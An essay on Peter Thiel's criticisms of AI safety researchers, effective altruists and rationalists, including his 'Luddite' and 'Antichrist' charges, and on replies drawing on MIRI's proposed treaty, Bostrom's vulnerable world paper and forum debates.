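# How AI safety researchers, effective altruists and rationalists answered Peter Thiel's attacks

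## What Thiel said about AI safety, and whom he named

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and made the first outside investment in Facebook. In 2016 he was the only major figure in Silicon Valley to back Donald Trump. He was also an early donor to the Singularity Institute, the first organisation devoted to the danger that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. Since 2022 he has attacked the institute and the movement that grew up around it. He first called the movement's members Luddites, meaning people who want to slow or stop technological progress in general. By autumn 2025 he was calling some of them "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

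### The people and the groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. For most of its history, MIRI focused on technical research into alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and keep doing so once it is smarter than they are. In a newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It hoped that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the same case to the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

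Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. The people around it call themselves rationalists, and AI has been one of their main subjects from the start. Effective altruism is a separate movement, though many people belong to both. Its members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good, and many have concluded that reducing the risk from AI is one of the best. Thiel seldom distinguishes between these groups.

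The other thinker Thiel keeps returning to is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford. Bostrom did more than anyone to establish the academic study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

### From transhumanist to Luddite

Thiel first described his disenchantment at length in a talk in late 2022, then again in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the Oxford version. He said that twenty years earlier, people thought of AI as somewhat dangerous but on the whole utopian, and the Singularity Institute wanted faster progress, with a little care taken to make the result friendly to humans. When he got back in touch with its people around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing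 AI forward. He said the group had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human biological limits, to something Luddite.

As proof, Thiel read out part of a post that Yudkowsky had published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, whose title announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". In that part, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should turn to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. Thiel told his 2022 audience that this was like handing out Kool-Aid at the People's Temple, the sect whose members died in a mass poisoning at Jonestown in 1978.

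*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises the whole post as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; it is still right to maximise the log odds of survival; and "dying with dignity" is the frame of mind in which to do it.

Yudkowsky defined dignity in terms of the log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so raising them from one in a million to two in a million adds as much as raising them from even to two to one. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes the passage in which Yudkowsky concludes that a project that doubles humanity's chances from roughly 0% to what is still roughly 0% has earned one bit of dignity.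 On this measure, a person can do worthwhile work without believing it will succeed.

Yudkowsky wanted the measure to guard against two temptations. One was to assume some convenient piece of luck because the real odds were hard to bear, and then plan for a world that does not exist. The other was to do something drastic and unethical because everything seemed to be at stake. The date of the post caused much confusion about how seriously to take it. The title was a joke, and MIRI had neither adopted such a strategy nor given up on reducing the risk. Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere, although his colleagues did not all share it to the same degree. In a survey the year before, the five MIRI researchers who replied gave probabilities of catastrophe from 66% to 98%.

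In the 2022 talk, Thiel turned from Yudkowsky directly to Bostrom. He called Bostrom a mouthpiece, "the mouth of Sauron", who was interesting only because he showed where the spirit of the age was heading. Thiel was discussing Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but there may be a black one, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Bostrom then asks what could make the world safe against such a draw. Thiel read out four of the paper's measures as a single programme: restrict technological development; make sure that no large population of actors has the usual human range of motives; establish extremely effective preventive policing; and establish effective global governance. Global governance bothered him most. He said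 the system would be no good if even one small island stayed outside it.

### The stagnation thesis

Thiel first mentioned AI risk 19 minutes and 40 seconds into his 27-minute speech at Oxford, according to the LessWrong thread *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*. As the title suggests, his main subject was his thesis that technology has stagnated, which he had been defending for many years. His quarrel with AI safety makes little sense without it.

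Thiel holds that technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. In one of two interviews that the Hoover Institution recorded on 8 October 2024, he said there had been plenty of progress in "the world of bits" but much less in the world of atoms. People in the 1960s expected supersonic travel everywhere and cures for all sorts of diseases. He prefers to measure progress economically, and says the average millennial is having a harder time than their parents did at the same age. He also argues that the world has perhaps a hundred times as many PhDs as it had in 1924, so if science is advancing at the same rate as it did then, the average PhD is 99% less productive.

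Thiel calls the slowdown "overdetermined", citing heavy regulation, bad schools and the possibility that earlier generations made all the easy discoveries. But he has come to stress fear. In his account, after Hiroshima, and especially after the hydrogen bomb, science began to look like a trap humanity was building for itself, and going slowly seemed better than racing towards Armageddon.

Nuclear power is his main example. On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he argued that India's bomb in the mid-1970s was the industry's turning point. It mattered more than the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because it showed how easily a country could go from a reactor to a weapon. In his account, the United States then had to accept an indefensible double standard, a world government with the power to police reactors, or so much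 regulation that nobody could afford to build a new plant, and it chose the regulation. Thiel thinks computers avoided this because they were "mostly inert" and what happened on the internet mostly stayed there. He expects AI to act on the physical world, and regulators to then treat it as they treat drugs.

Thiel does not think the slowdown was all bad. He told Rogan that a world that had kept accelerating on every front, with hypersonic weapons and small reactors everywhere, might have blown itself up by now. But he objects to what the slowdown does to society. He argued to the Hoover Institution that a society without growth becomes a zero-sum contest in which people grow nastier and politics more autocratic.

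### "Winning the arguments"

Thiel told Rogan that he didn't like the effective altruists or the Luddites, but that "this time around they are winning the arguments", a remark his critics on LessWrong noticed with some pleasure. He restated their case fairly. They argue, he said, that AI companies promise to be ethical and restrained and then cut corners, so the optimistic story is corporate propaganda and somebody has to regulate the industry globally. He disagreed only with the last step. Global control over computing power, an idea he attributed to the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, sounded to him "even worse" than the danger it was supposed to prevent.

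Thiel was scathing about his own side's performance. He said that if the best future Silicon Valley could offer was one in which people went the way of horses to the glue factory, that probably made him want to become a Luddite too. He argued that the public feared Dr Strangelove, the mad scientist of Stanley Kubrick's film, but not Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, who he said would put everyone on a bicycle to save the planet. He thought AI had its own equivalent of Thunberg, and that this side would prove surprisingly strong. He therefore expected governments to regulate or outlaw AI, as they had so many other lines of innovation.

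Two months later, in the Hoover interviews, Thiel judged the debate the same way. He said the effective altruists were right that the technology had "a lot of dangerous corner cases". He dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence as transhumanist nonsense and worried instead about weapons. He reasoned that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its human operator, which gives armies a reason to build drones that work without one, and that competition between the United States and China could take this a long way.

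### Why he fears a world state more

Up to this point, Thiel seems to accept much of what AI safety researchers say about the danger but reject their solution. In the first Hoover interview, he criticized people who study existential risk for not being apocalyptic enough. He said each of them worries about a single danger, such as nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered viruses or AI. He would like to lock them all in a room until they agreed on how to rank these dangers, and he would add totalitarian world government to the list.

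Thiel ranks the danger of a world state so high partly because nobody could undo it. People can flee an ordinary tyranny or compare it with a rival, but a world state would leave them nowhere to flee and no rival for comparison. In the second conversation with the Hoover Institution he likened it to "East Germany with no escape", and wondered how high taxes would go once nobody could move to avoid them. Controlling AI would make matters worse, because the state would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone anywhere from programming a dangerous system. He cited Lord Acton, the Victorian historian, on how absolute power corrupts. He added that enlightened people believe in the wisdom of crowds, whereas crowds in the Bible are mad, and that a world state would be the largest crowd of all.

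Thiel would put a world state first on the list of dangers partly because he thinks it is neglected. Everyone already worries about nuclear war and runaway technology, he said, and people can use the word "Armageddon" in polite company. Hardly anyone worries about a world state, because it is presented as the solution to all the other dangers. He also doubts that it would work, since the world could have a single government and the AI could still go mad.

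From this point on, he described the choice in religious terms. Armageddon is the final catastrophe of the Book of Revelation. The Antichrist is the enemy of Christ who rules before the end, and for Thiel the name can refer to a person, an ideology or a system that wins world power by promising peace and safety. He contrasted his question, "Antichrist or Armageddon", with the slogan of a 1946 film about the atom bomb, "One World or None". He argued that both phrases describe the same dilemma, but that people given the secular version tend to favour world government because nobody wants "none", while people given the religious version see two evils and look for a third way. He had no detailed third way. He said that technologies such as AI are dangerous, but that not developing them is even more dangerous.

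In this interview he also mentioned effective altruism by name for the first time, though in passing. He said the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, a great philanthropist, "an effective altruist".

### The lectures and the essays

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Thiel at length. Thiel again started from stagnation since the 1970s, as The Nation (2025) recounted, and again contrasted Armageddon with a world state. This time he linked the world state to a person. When asked about the Antichrist, he brought up Thunberg, according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*.

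That September and October he gave four lectures on the subject at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, organised by the Acts 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit for people in technology. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) noted beforehand that they were sold out and off the record. But Reuters obtained transcripts and audio and used them in a story about charity, *Peter Thiel in talk on ‘Antichrist’ says he told Elon Musk* (Dastin, 2025). The next day the *Washington Post* published its own account from recordings.

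The most widely repeated sentence comes from Thiel's opening lecture on 15 September, where he said the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which relays the *Post*'s account, quotes his next words: "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." Just before this, he had said that in the 17th or 18th century the Antichrist would have been a Dr Strangelove. A year earlier, he had used the same pair of figures to explain why his side was losing an argument.

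In the second lecture, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel added Bostrom to the list. He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as examples of "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". This differs slightly from his first statement, in which Yudkowsky was the type of person the Antichrist would be, rather than a foot soldier for an Antichrist who has yet to appear and whom Thiel never identified.

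Thiel has since taken the argument to a wider and more Catholic audience. He and Sam Wolfe published a first essay on it in *First Things*, a conservative Catholic journal. In March 2026 he repeated the lectures in Rome, where Italian politicians called his ideas scandalous (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). He and Wolfe published a second essay in July. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the Antichrist of that essay as a kindly administrator who talks of safety and ethics, harmonises the world's regulations, and cites climate change, nuclear war and AI as grounds for taking more authority. Despite the word "legionnaires", Lichtenberg reads Thiel as thinking that AI safety researchers are naive rather than sinister, and that the treaties and moratoriums they ask for would leave a future tyrant with the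 machinery he needed.

During the Rome lectures, RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?* contrasted Thiel with Pope Leo XIV, who had warned of the dangers of AI and called for stronger regulation. By July, Lichtenberg wrote, Thiel had reportedly extended his argument to Leo, describing him as another man serving the Antichrist without knowing it.

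## Is AI safety Luddite? Replies to the first charge

A person can oppose technological progress in general, oppose a particular invention while welcoming the rest, or want much the same inventions as everybody else but in a safer order, such as a vaccine before an engineered virus. Thiel's "Luddite" covers all three positions. When he spoke of a Luddite "who wants to stop all science" and offered Yudkowsky as an example, he was accusing Yudkowsky of opposing progress in general.

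On the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Are you anti-technology?* with a no. They list technologies that they champion in public: nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. If a mad invention endangers only customers who understand the risk, they would let the customers decide. They even approve of London burning so much coal while it industrialised, although the smoke gave bystanders lung cancer, because living standards rose across the board. Greta Thunberg, whom Thiel pairs with Yudkowsky, would probably disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares also agree with Thiel about nuclear power, his main example of a technology that fear destroyed.

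They make an exception for superintelligence because everyone stands to lose. Gambling with one's own life differs from gambling with the lives of customers or bystanders, and both differ from gambling with the whole species, especially when the field is immature and the odds are awful. A critic can dispute the odds, but someone who accepts them can reach the same conclusion without disliking technology in general.

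### How much MIRI would halt

A ban on one technology can still greatly restrict others, so the terms matter. MIRI's draft treaty for the halt it wants, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. Developers would have to report any training run of more than 10²² arithmetic operations and submit to inspection, and nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10²⁵, ten times that limit, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility. Sixteen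 H100s cost about $500,000, and a well-funded university lab owns roughly that much computing power.

The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, new ways of making them, and training methods that greatly increase general capabilities or need far less computation. As a precedent, MIRI cites the "born secret" doctrine of the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated certain nuclear knowledge as classified from the moment anyone discovered it. AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would stay legal. If sanctions and other pressure failed, states could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

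MIRI therefore opposes one technology. It wants the halt to give researchers time to learn how to design superhuman minds safely before anyone builds them, and it sets no deadline for that research.

Thiel could fairly answer that the exception is enormous, because he thinks computing is the one field in which progress has not slowed since about 1970. Banning computing's most powerful branch and controlling better chips would take away much of the progress he thinks is left. That is a serious objection to the treaty, but "all science" is still an inaccurate description of what MIRI wants to stop.

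### Belfield's reply

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered Thiel's Oxford speech soon afterwards in a Vox article, *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (Belfield, 2023). He accepts part of the stagnation thesis, that real wages for many British and American workers have stagnated since the 1970s. But he thinks too much talent and capital went into online shopping, social media and surveillance, and he points out that PayPal, Facebook and Palantir, the companies that made Thiel rich, belong to those industries.

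Thiel told an Oxford audience that science in the universities stalled because people came to find science and technology "just too dangerous". Belfield, who spends a fair amount of his time urging technologists to consider their responsibilities for what they build, says he does not typically encounter too much fear. His testimony is useful but weak evidence, because he would not meet scientists whom fear had driven out of a field, and because in Thiel's own account of nuclear power the frightened people were mostly in government.

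Belfield's next argument is stronger. Many powerful technologies are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm. Nuclear physics led to both the bomb and reliable carbon-free power. Biotechnology produced vaccines at record speed, but it also lets scientists deliberately make diseases more virulent. He thinks these technologies already move faster than society can manage, so a general call for more speed makes the problem worse.

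He also denies that slowing down is the only alternative. Existential risk researchers favour differential technology development, which means speeding up safe or defensive technologies relative to dangerous ones. His examples are a Founders Pledge fund that promotes low-carbon steel and concrete, a startup called Alvea that was trying to make vaccines more quickly, and the AI company Anthropic, which he describes as trying to speed up alignment and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

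In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that the order of inventions could matter even if humanity will eventually invent everything. A defence that arrives before the weapon can prevent a disaster, and if the weapon comes first, developing the defence sooner shortens the time during which safety depends on luck. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper or smaller process would make it easier to produce material for bombs, and he would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This policy requires some ability to predict which inventions will be dangerous. It also fails wherever attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

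The sorting can be hard. Anthropic, for example, has become one of the leading developers of the general-purpose AI that MIRI wants to halt. The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what are now the leading AI companies. If he is right, people worried about AI have done a good deal to speed it up, which counts against calling them Luddites.

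Finally, Belfield calls for safety tests for high-risk AI, stricter requirements for biological laboratories and international agreements like those on climate and nuclear arms. He says it is a fantasy to think that individual action, the invisible hand and going faster could be enough. He mostly asserts this, and spends several sentences on the estate Thiel bought in New Zealand as a refuge. Nielsen supplies the economic argument that Belfield leaves out. Much of safety is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they have paid, so a market provides too little of it. The standard remedy is to tax a product for the harm it does to outsiders, and Nielsen raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax". He sees difficulties with it, since the worst harms lie in the future and AI models also do outsiders a lot of good.

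### A libertarian case against the AI companies

Belfield's title implies that libertarians have nothing to contribute. Yet one advocate of a worldwide AI shutdown has argued that what the AI companies are doing is already wrong under strict libertarian principles. The argument does not mention Thiel, but it starts from principles much closer to his own.

One reply compares AI companies to a factory owner who fills his neighbour's air with lead dust. Most libertarians agree that the owner should pay for the damage. If he might do more damage than he could pay for, he should carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits when his gamble succeeds and his neighbours bear the losses when it fails, which amounts to theft. AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, so they should have to carry insurance too.

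Ordinary liability insurance would not work. If everyone died, no one would be left to pay or collect claims, so insurers would sell the policy for next to nothing. Under "apocalypse insurance," a company would instead compensate every person it endangers in advance, in exchange for permission to take the risk. Safer companies would pay less.

Suppose, for example, that a company's project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that each person would accept a payment of $1 million multiplied by the chance of death. The company would owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion in total, and would have to stop. If the chance were one in a billion, it would owe $8 million in total and could continue. The same libertarian principle applies in both cases, so whether the company must stop depends on the probability, which is what the two sides disagree about most.

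The proposal's author does not believe that the world could organise such a scheme, and turns to governments as a last resort because they are the only existing institutions of that kind. The argument is therefore close to Belfield's, with states enforcing limits. It shows that a libertarian can object to the AI companies without giving up any principles, but it does much less to reassure someone who fears the enforcers more than the companies.

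### What Bostrom proposed

According to Reason, Thiel made a more specific charge against Bostrom, that he is one of those who "argue for world government to stop science". Checking this requires a closer reading of Bostrom's paper.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that Bostrom's urn of inventions holds at least one black ball. His more exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing what almost everyone abhors. Nothing reliably makes states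 cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

He illustrates it by imagining that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The government could ban nuclear physics, but somebody would eventually leak or rediscover the secret. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but never all of them. Of the millions of people able to make a bomb, a few hundred would want to use one, and they would destroy cities.

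Instead of putting the means of destruction in everyone's hands, a black ball might reward whichever great power strikes first, or tempt billions of people into small harms that add up, as in a far worse version of global warming. It might also destroy civilisation by accident. The Manhattan Project's scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Bostrom imagines that their calculations had instead left a 1% chance, which ten more years of study could have ruled out. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. MIRI describes a similar problem in the race to superintelligence, where nobody gains from a machine that goes rogue but no state wants to fall behind.

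Bostrom then considers the four possible remedies that Thiel read out. He dismisses the first, restricting technological development in general, as "exceedingly unpromising". He says that stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. On this point he is at least as hostile to stagnation as Thiel is.

Bostrom also expects little from changing people's motives. Suppose someone halved the number of people willing to commit mass murder. Nobody knows how many such people a future weapon would require, and plausible answers span several orders of magnitude. Halving a number changes it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the risk falls by 5% to 10%, the range he suggests.

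That leaves policing and global governance. His most notorious passage describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would be necessary too, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions.

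Bostrom argues that strong policing and governance would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even in a vulnerable world, so Thiel's phrase is wrong about their purpose. Thiel has a better case on world government. Bostrom says that his argument gives a "considerable reason in favor" of comprehensive surveillance and global governance, in proportion to how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is, and that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He warns against waiting for the danger to appear, since a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only hours ahead. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient.

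But Bostrom offers no overall verdict. He also gives the objection that matters most to Thiel, which is that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress" because no rival would remain to show a better way. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, one commenter complains that people often misread him and insists that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a biological weapon that a single person could use to kill billions. That defence goes too far, because Bostrom's abstract says that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance.

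A reader on LessWrong complained that Thiel had grossly misquoted Bostrom's paper at Oxford. The review *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)* describes that speech as a remake of his November 2022 talk at Stanford. At Stanford, Thiel read out Bostrom's four remedies almost word for word, but he distorted them by presenting them as a programme to carry out in full. Bostrom had listed them as theoretical possibilities and then rejected the first two as general solutions. In the Hoover interviews, the interviewer quoted Bostrom more loosely. In the transcript at The Singju Post, he reads out a sentence of Bostrom's on global governance that includes a list of threats, among them "techno threats", which the original sentence does not contain.

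### How LessWrong took the speeches

Readers on LessWrong discussed both speeches, and many made the same complaint: Thiel had mocked the pessimists without giving any technical reason to think them wrong. One noted that Thiel accepted Bostrom's choice between a deadly technology and a repressive state, and simply feared the state more, like a patient who would rather risk the cancer than the chemotherapy. Another was disappointed that he regretted the lack of technological answers to climate change and nuclear weapons and then had none to offer for AI. (Some also doubted that he meant what he said.)

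At Stanford, Thiel touched on the technical question, but his argument helped his opponents' case. He reasoned that anyone who takes Darwin or Machiavelli seriously should expect every agent to look after itself, so nobody could be sure that a superhuman AI was aligned. He called this a very deep problem that people had avoided for twenty years. One reader could not tell whether Thiel thought the danger was real or thought the pessimists had talked themselves into it.

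Some commenters on the forum disagreed with Bostrom. One recommended *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, whose argument goes further than Thiel's. *Enlightenment values* argues that Bostrom gives no mechanism that would keep a world state devoted to preventing catastrophe. Every ambitious group would try to capture the state, and its rulers could survive and prosper while billions died. The state would also have its own reasons to look for black balls, since bio-weapons, killer drones and powerful AI would all help it stay in power. Another commenter rejected Bostrom's hypothesis, arguing that an appeal to unknown inventions can justify banning anything. Nobody can prove, for example, that the next vaccine won't kill everyone fifteen years later. This objection is stronger against a total ban than against Bostrom, who asks for the capacity to respond and leaves open whether the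 benefits of having it would outweigh the drawbacks.

Several readers looked for something to learn from Thiel. The most interesting attempt came from a reader who suggested that people who work on AI risk might be mostly right about the dangers and still belong to a culture that stifles progress when it should be looking for a way to proceed safely. On this reading, Thiel's complaint is about habits of mind, and a list of technologies that Yudkowsky likes does not fully answer it. A better answer is that MIRI spent two decades looking for a way to make superhuman AI safe, and called for a halt when it concluded that the attempt was failing.

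One commenter on the Oxford speech agreed with Thiel. He found the forum's alarm excessive and wanted people to keep building and deal with side effects as they appeared, as engineers always have. He could name many ways in which research on more dangerous viruses might go wrong, but few serious harms from the language models of early 2023, and he expected society to be better prepared by the time AI became dangerous. Others replied that they disputed exactly this last assumption. The commenter then asked whether anyone had ever worked out in advance how to manage a new technology. The lack of good examples is part of why Yudkowsky despairs, because he expects AI to improve so quickly that alignment has to be solved before superintelligence arrives. The economist Robin Hanson expects a slower transition, with time to correct mistakes, and so sees little point in doing much now.

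## The Antichrist argument and the answers to its premises

Thiel argues by analogy and scripture, and people who disagree with him often cannot tell which step they reject. To help them, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, wrote out his argument as a chain of premises, in religious and secular versions. The post neither endorses nor criticises Thiel's view. The member sent Thiel a draft but got no reply, so the post is an outsider's reading, though it relies heavily on Thiel's own words.

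### The argument in two versions

The religious version has five steps:

1. The Antichrist will promise peace and safety, and will bring about a stagnant world state.
2. AI is the only technology with much promise of ending stagnation.
3. The Antichrist will therefore try to slow and regulate AI for the sake of peace and safety.
4. Effective altruists want the same thing for the same reason.
5. Effective altruists are therefore the Antichrist.

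Thiel takes the promise of peace partly from René Girard, the French theorist who was his mentor at Stanford. Girard's Antichrist imitates Christ and boasts of delivering the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised but failed to bring. Thiel finds the slogan "peace and safety" in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and he thinks some of the machinery the Antichrist would use already exists. He says that the American drug regulator in effect regulates medicines everywhere, because other countries defer to it, and that nobody could design a small nuclear reactor and simply build it in Argentina. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) reports that in San Francisco he added tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions to the list.

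The secular version of the argument drops the theology but keeps the fear of tyranny. Totalitarian governments often come to power by claiming that they need authority to protect people from something worse. So one way to spot a tyranny early is to look for people who demand costly action against a threat that is not very big. AI safety supposedly fits this description, because AI will not be very transformative and governments will probably regulate it out of existence anyway. Regulation would be costly because AI looks like the only source of growth in the near future, and people without growth fight over what already exists. The conclusion is that people should, at the margin, accept more risk from new technology in exchange for more growth.

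That conclusion is much milder than the religious one. Many effective altruists could accept it for most technologies, and Yudkowsky and Soares already accept it for nuclear power.

### Whether the conclusions follow

The religious version of the argument is invalid as it stands. If the Antichrist will want to slow AI and effective altruists want to slow it too, it follows only that they share a goal. In the same way, a burglar and a cat-sitter may both want to know when the neighbours are away. The simplest repair is to add the premise that only the Antichrist and his servants would slow AI for the sake of safety. This makes the argument valid, but only someone who already believed the conclusion would grant the new premise.

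Thiel's word "legionnaires" suggests a better premise, that whoever helps build the institutions the Antichrist would need is serving him, whatever they intend. This could be true, but it also covers more people than Thiel would like, since a world tyrant would need to find dissidents as well as close laboratories, and Palantir sells data analysis to governments. Even if the premise is true, someone still has to estimate how much an AI treaty would raise the chance of lasting tyranny and how much it would lower the chance of catastrophe. That is an ordinary policy question, and calling one side legionnaires does not help answer it. Lichtenberg thinks the label does harm, because nobody can discuss any version of AI regulation in good faith with people they take for the Antichrist's soldiers.

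The secular version of the argument identifies would-be tyrants only if the threat they warn about is small, and Thiel and Yudkowsky disagree about how large it is. One of the two reasons for thinking the threat small is also circular. If AI is harmless because governments will regulate it out of existence, opponents of regulation cannot cite its harmlessness as a reason not to regulate.

The link between stagnation and conflict is weaker than it looks if it rests on Girard, who held that people mostly want things because other people want them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, illustrates this with two children who fight over one toy in a room with hundreds of others, a fight that more toys would not stop. Thiel can still argue that people compromise more easily when the economy is growing, but that is an economic argument that owes little to Girard.

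### Thiel's forecasts and the events of 2026

Thiel has said that without AI "there's just nothing going on". He has also said that AI is roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s and may not be enough to end the stagnation. These remarks are compatible, because AI could be the only source of growth available and still be a weak one. But the danger of AI and the growth lost by slowing it both depend on how powerful it is. If it is another internet, slowing it would give up a good deal of growth without deciding the fate of civilisation. If it is much more powerful than that, both the lost growth and the danger would be enormous.

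Thiel explained his doubts to Douthat by saying that Silicon Valley is fixated on IQ, whereas society has had plenty of smart people and has been stuck for other reasons. If AI turned out to be smart only in a conventional, conformist way, he said, it might not get society unstuck.

Mathematics has since provided a fairly clean test of this. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Some of the work was also unconventional. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable in general. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz,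 a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Thiel could accept all of these theorems and still ask when the average worker will be better off. He thinks progress gets stuck at factories, clinical trials and planning permission, and a proof needs none of these, so the theorems don't settle his forecast about society. But they make it much harder to maintain that more intelligence would not help, which was one of the grounds for calling the threat small. They also suggest that slowing AI down would mean giving up more benefits, which is a point in Thiel's favour.

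His other forecast, that governments would regulate or outlaw AI, has partly come true. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

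But Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, and an industry can survive licensing, as the drug industry has. The controls also came from one national government, led by the president Thiel backed in 2016, and required neither a treaty nor a world state. Thiel might reply that other countries tend to adopt American rules, as they have with medicines. Even so, the AI industry is far from being forced "out of existence".

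### The religious replies

In a one-sentence statement to the *Washington Post*, which Newser reprints, Yudkowsky said he understood that authorities from multiple Christian denominations did not consider it compatible with conventional Christian belief to identify the Antichrist with proposals to regulate AI. This is a sensible way to handle a religious charge, because he claims no expertise and leaves the matter to Christians. But learning that Thiel's theology is unorthodox won't reassure someone who fears a world state, and the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wants is just the kind of thing such a person fears.

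*Bostrom Goes Unheard* discusses a podcast interview that Bostrom gave before the San Francisco lectures. One listener summed it up by saying that Bostrom regretted his focus on AI risk and now worried that a fearful herd would crush AI and destroy humanity's potential. The summary may well exaggerate, but if it is roughly right, Bostrom shared a good part of Thiel's fear, although Thiel had repeatedly called him the Antichrist, according to the same piece.

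The theological case against Thiel is stronger than Yudkowsky's one sentence suggests. On the usual reading, the verse about "peace and safety" describes people who think all is well until Christ's return surprises them, not an Antichrist who promises peace. The *ESV Study Bible* suggests comparing the verse with a passage in Jeremiah in which false prophets answer Jeremiah's warnings by saying that invasion is far off. Many AI safety researchers would identify with Jeremiah and see Thiel as one of the false prophets.

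Thiel has a partial answer, since he too is warning people of something they do not expect. Christian thinkers call the force that holds back the Antichrist the katechon, and Thiel admits there is always a risk that the katechon becomes the Antichrist.

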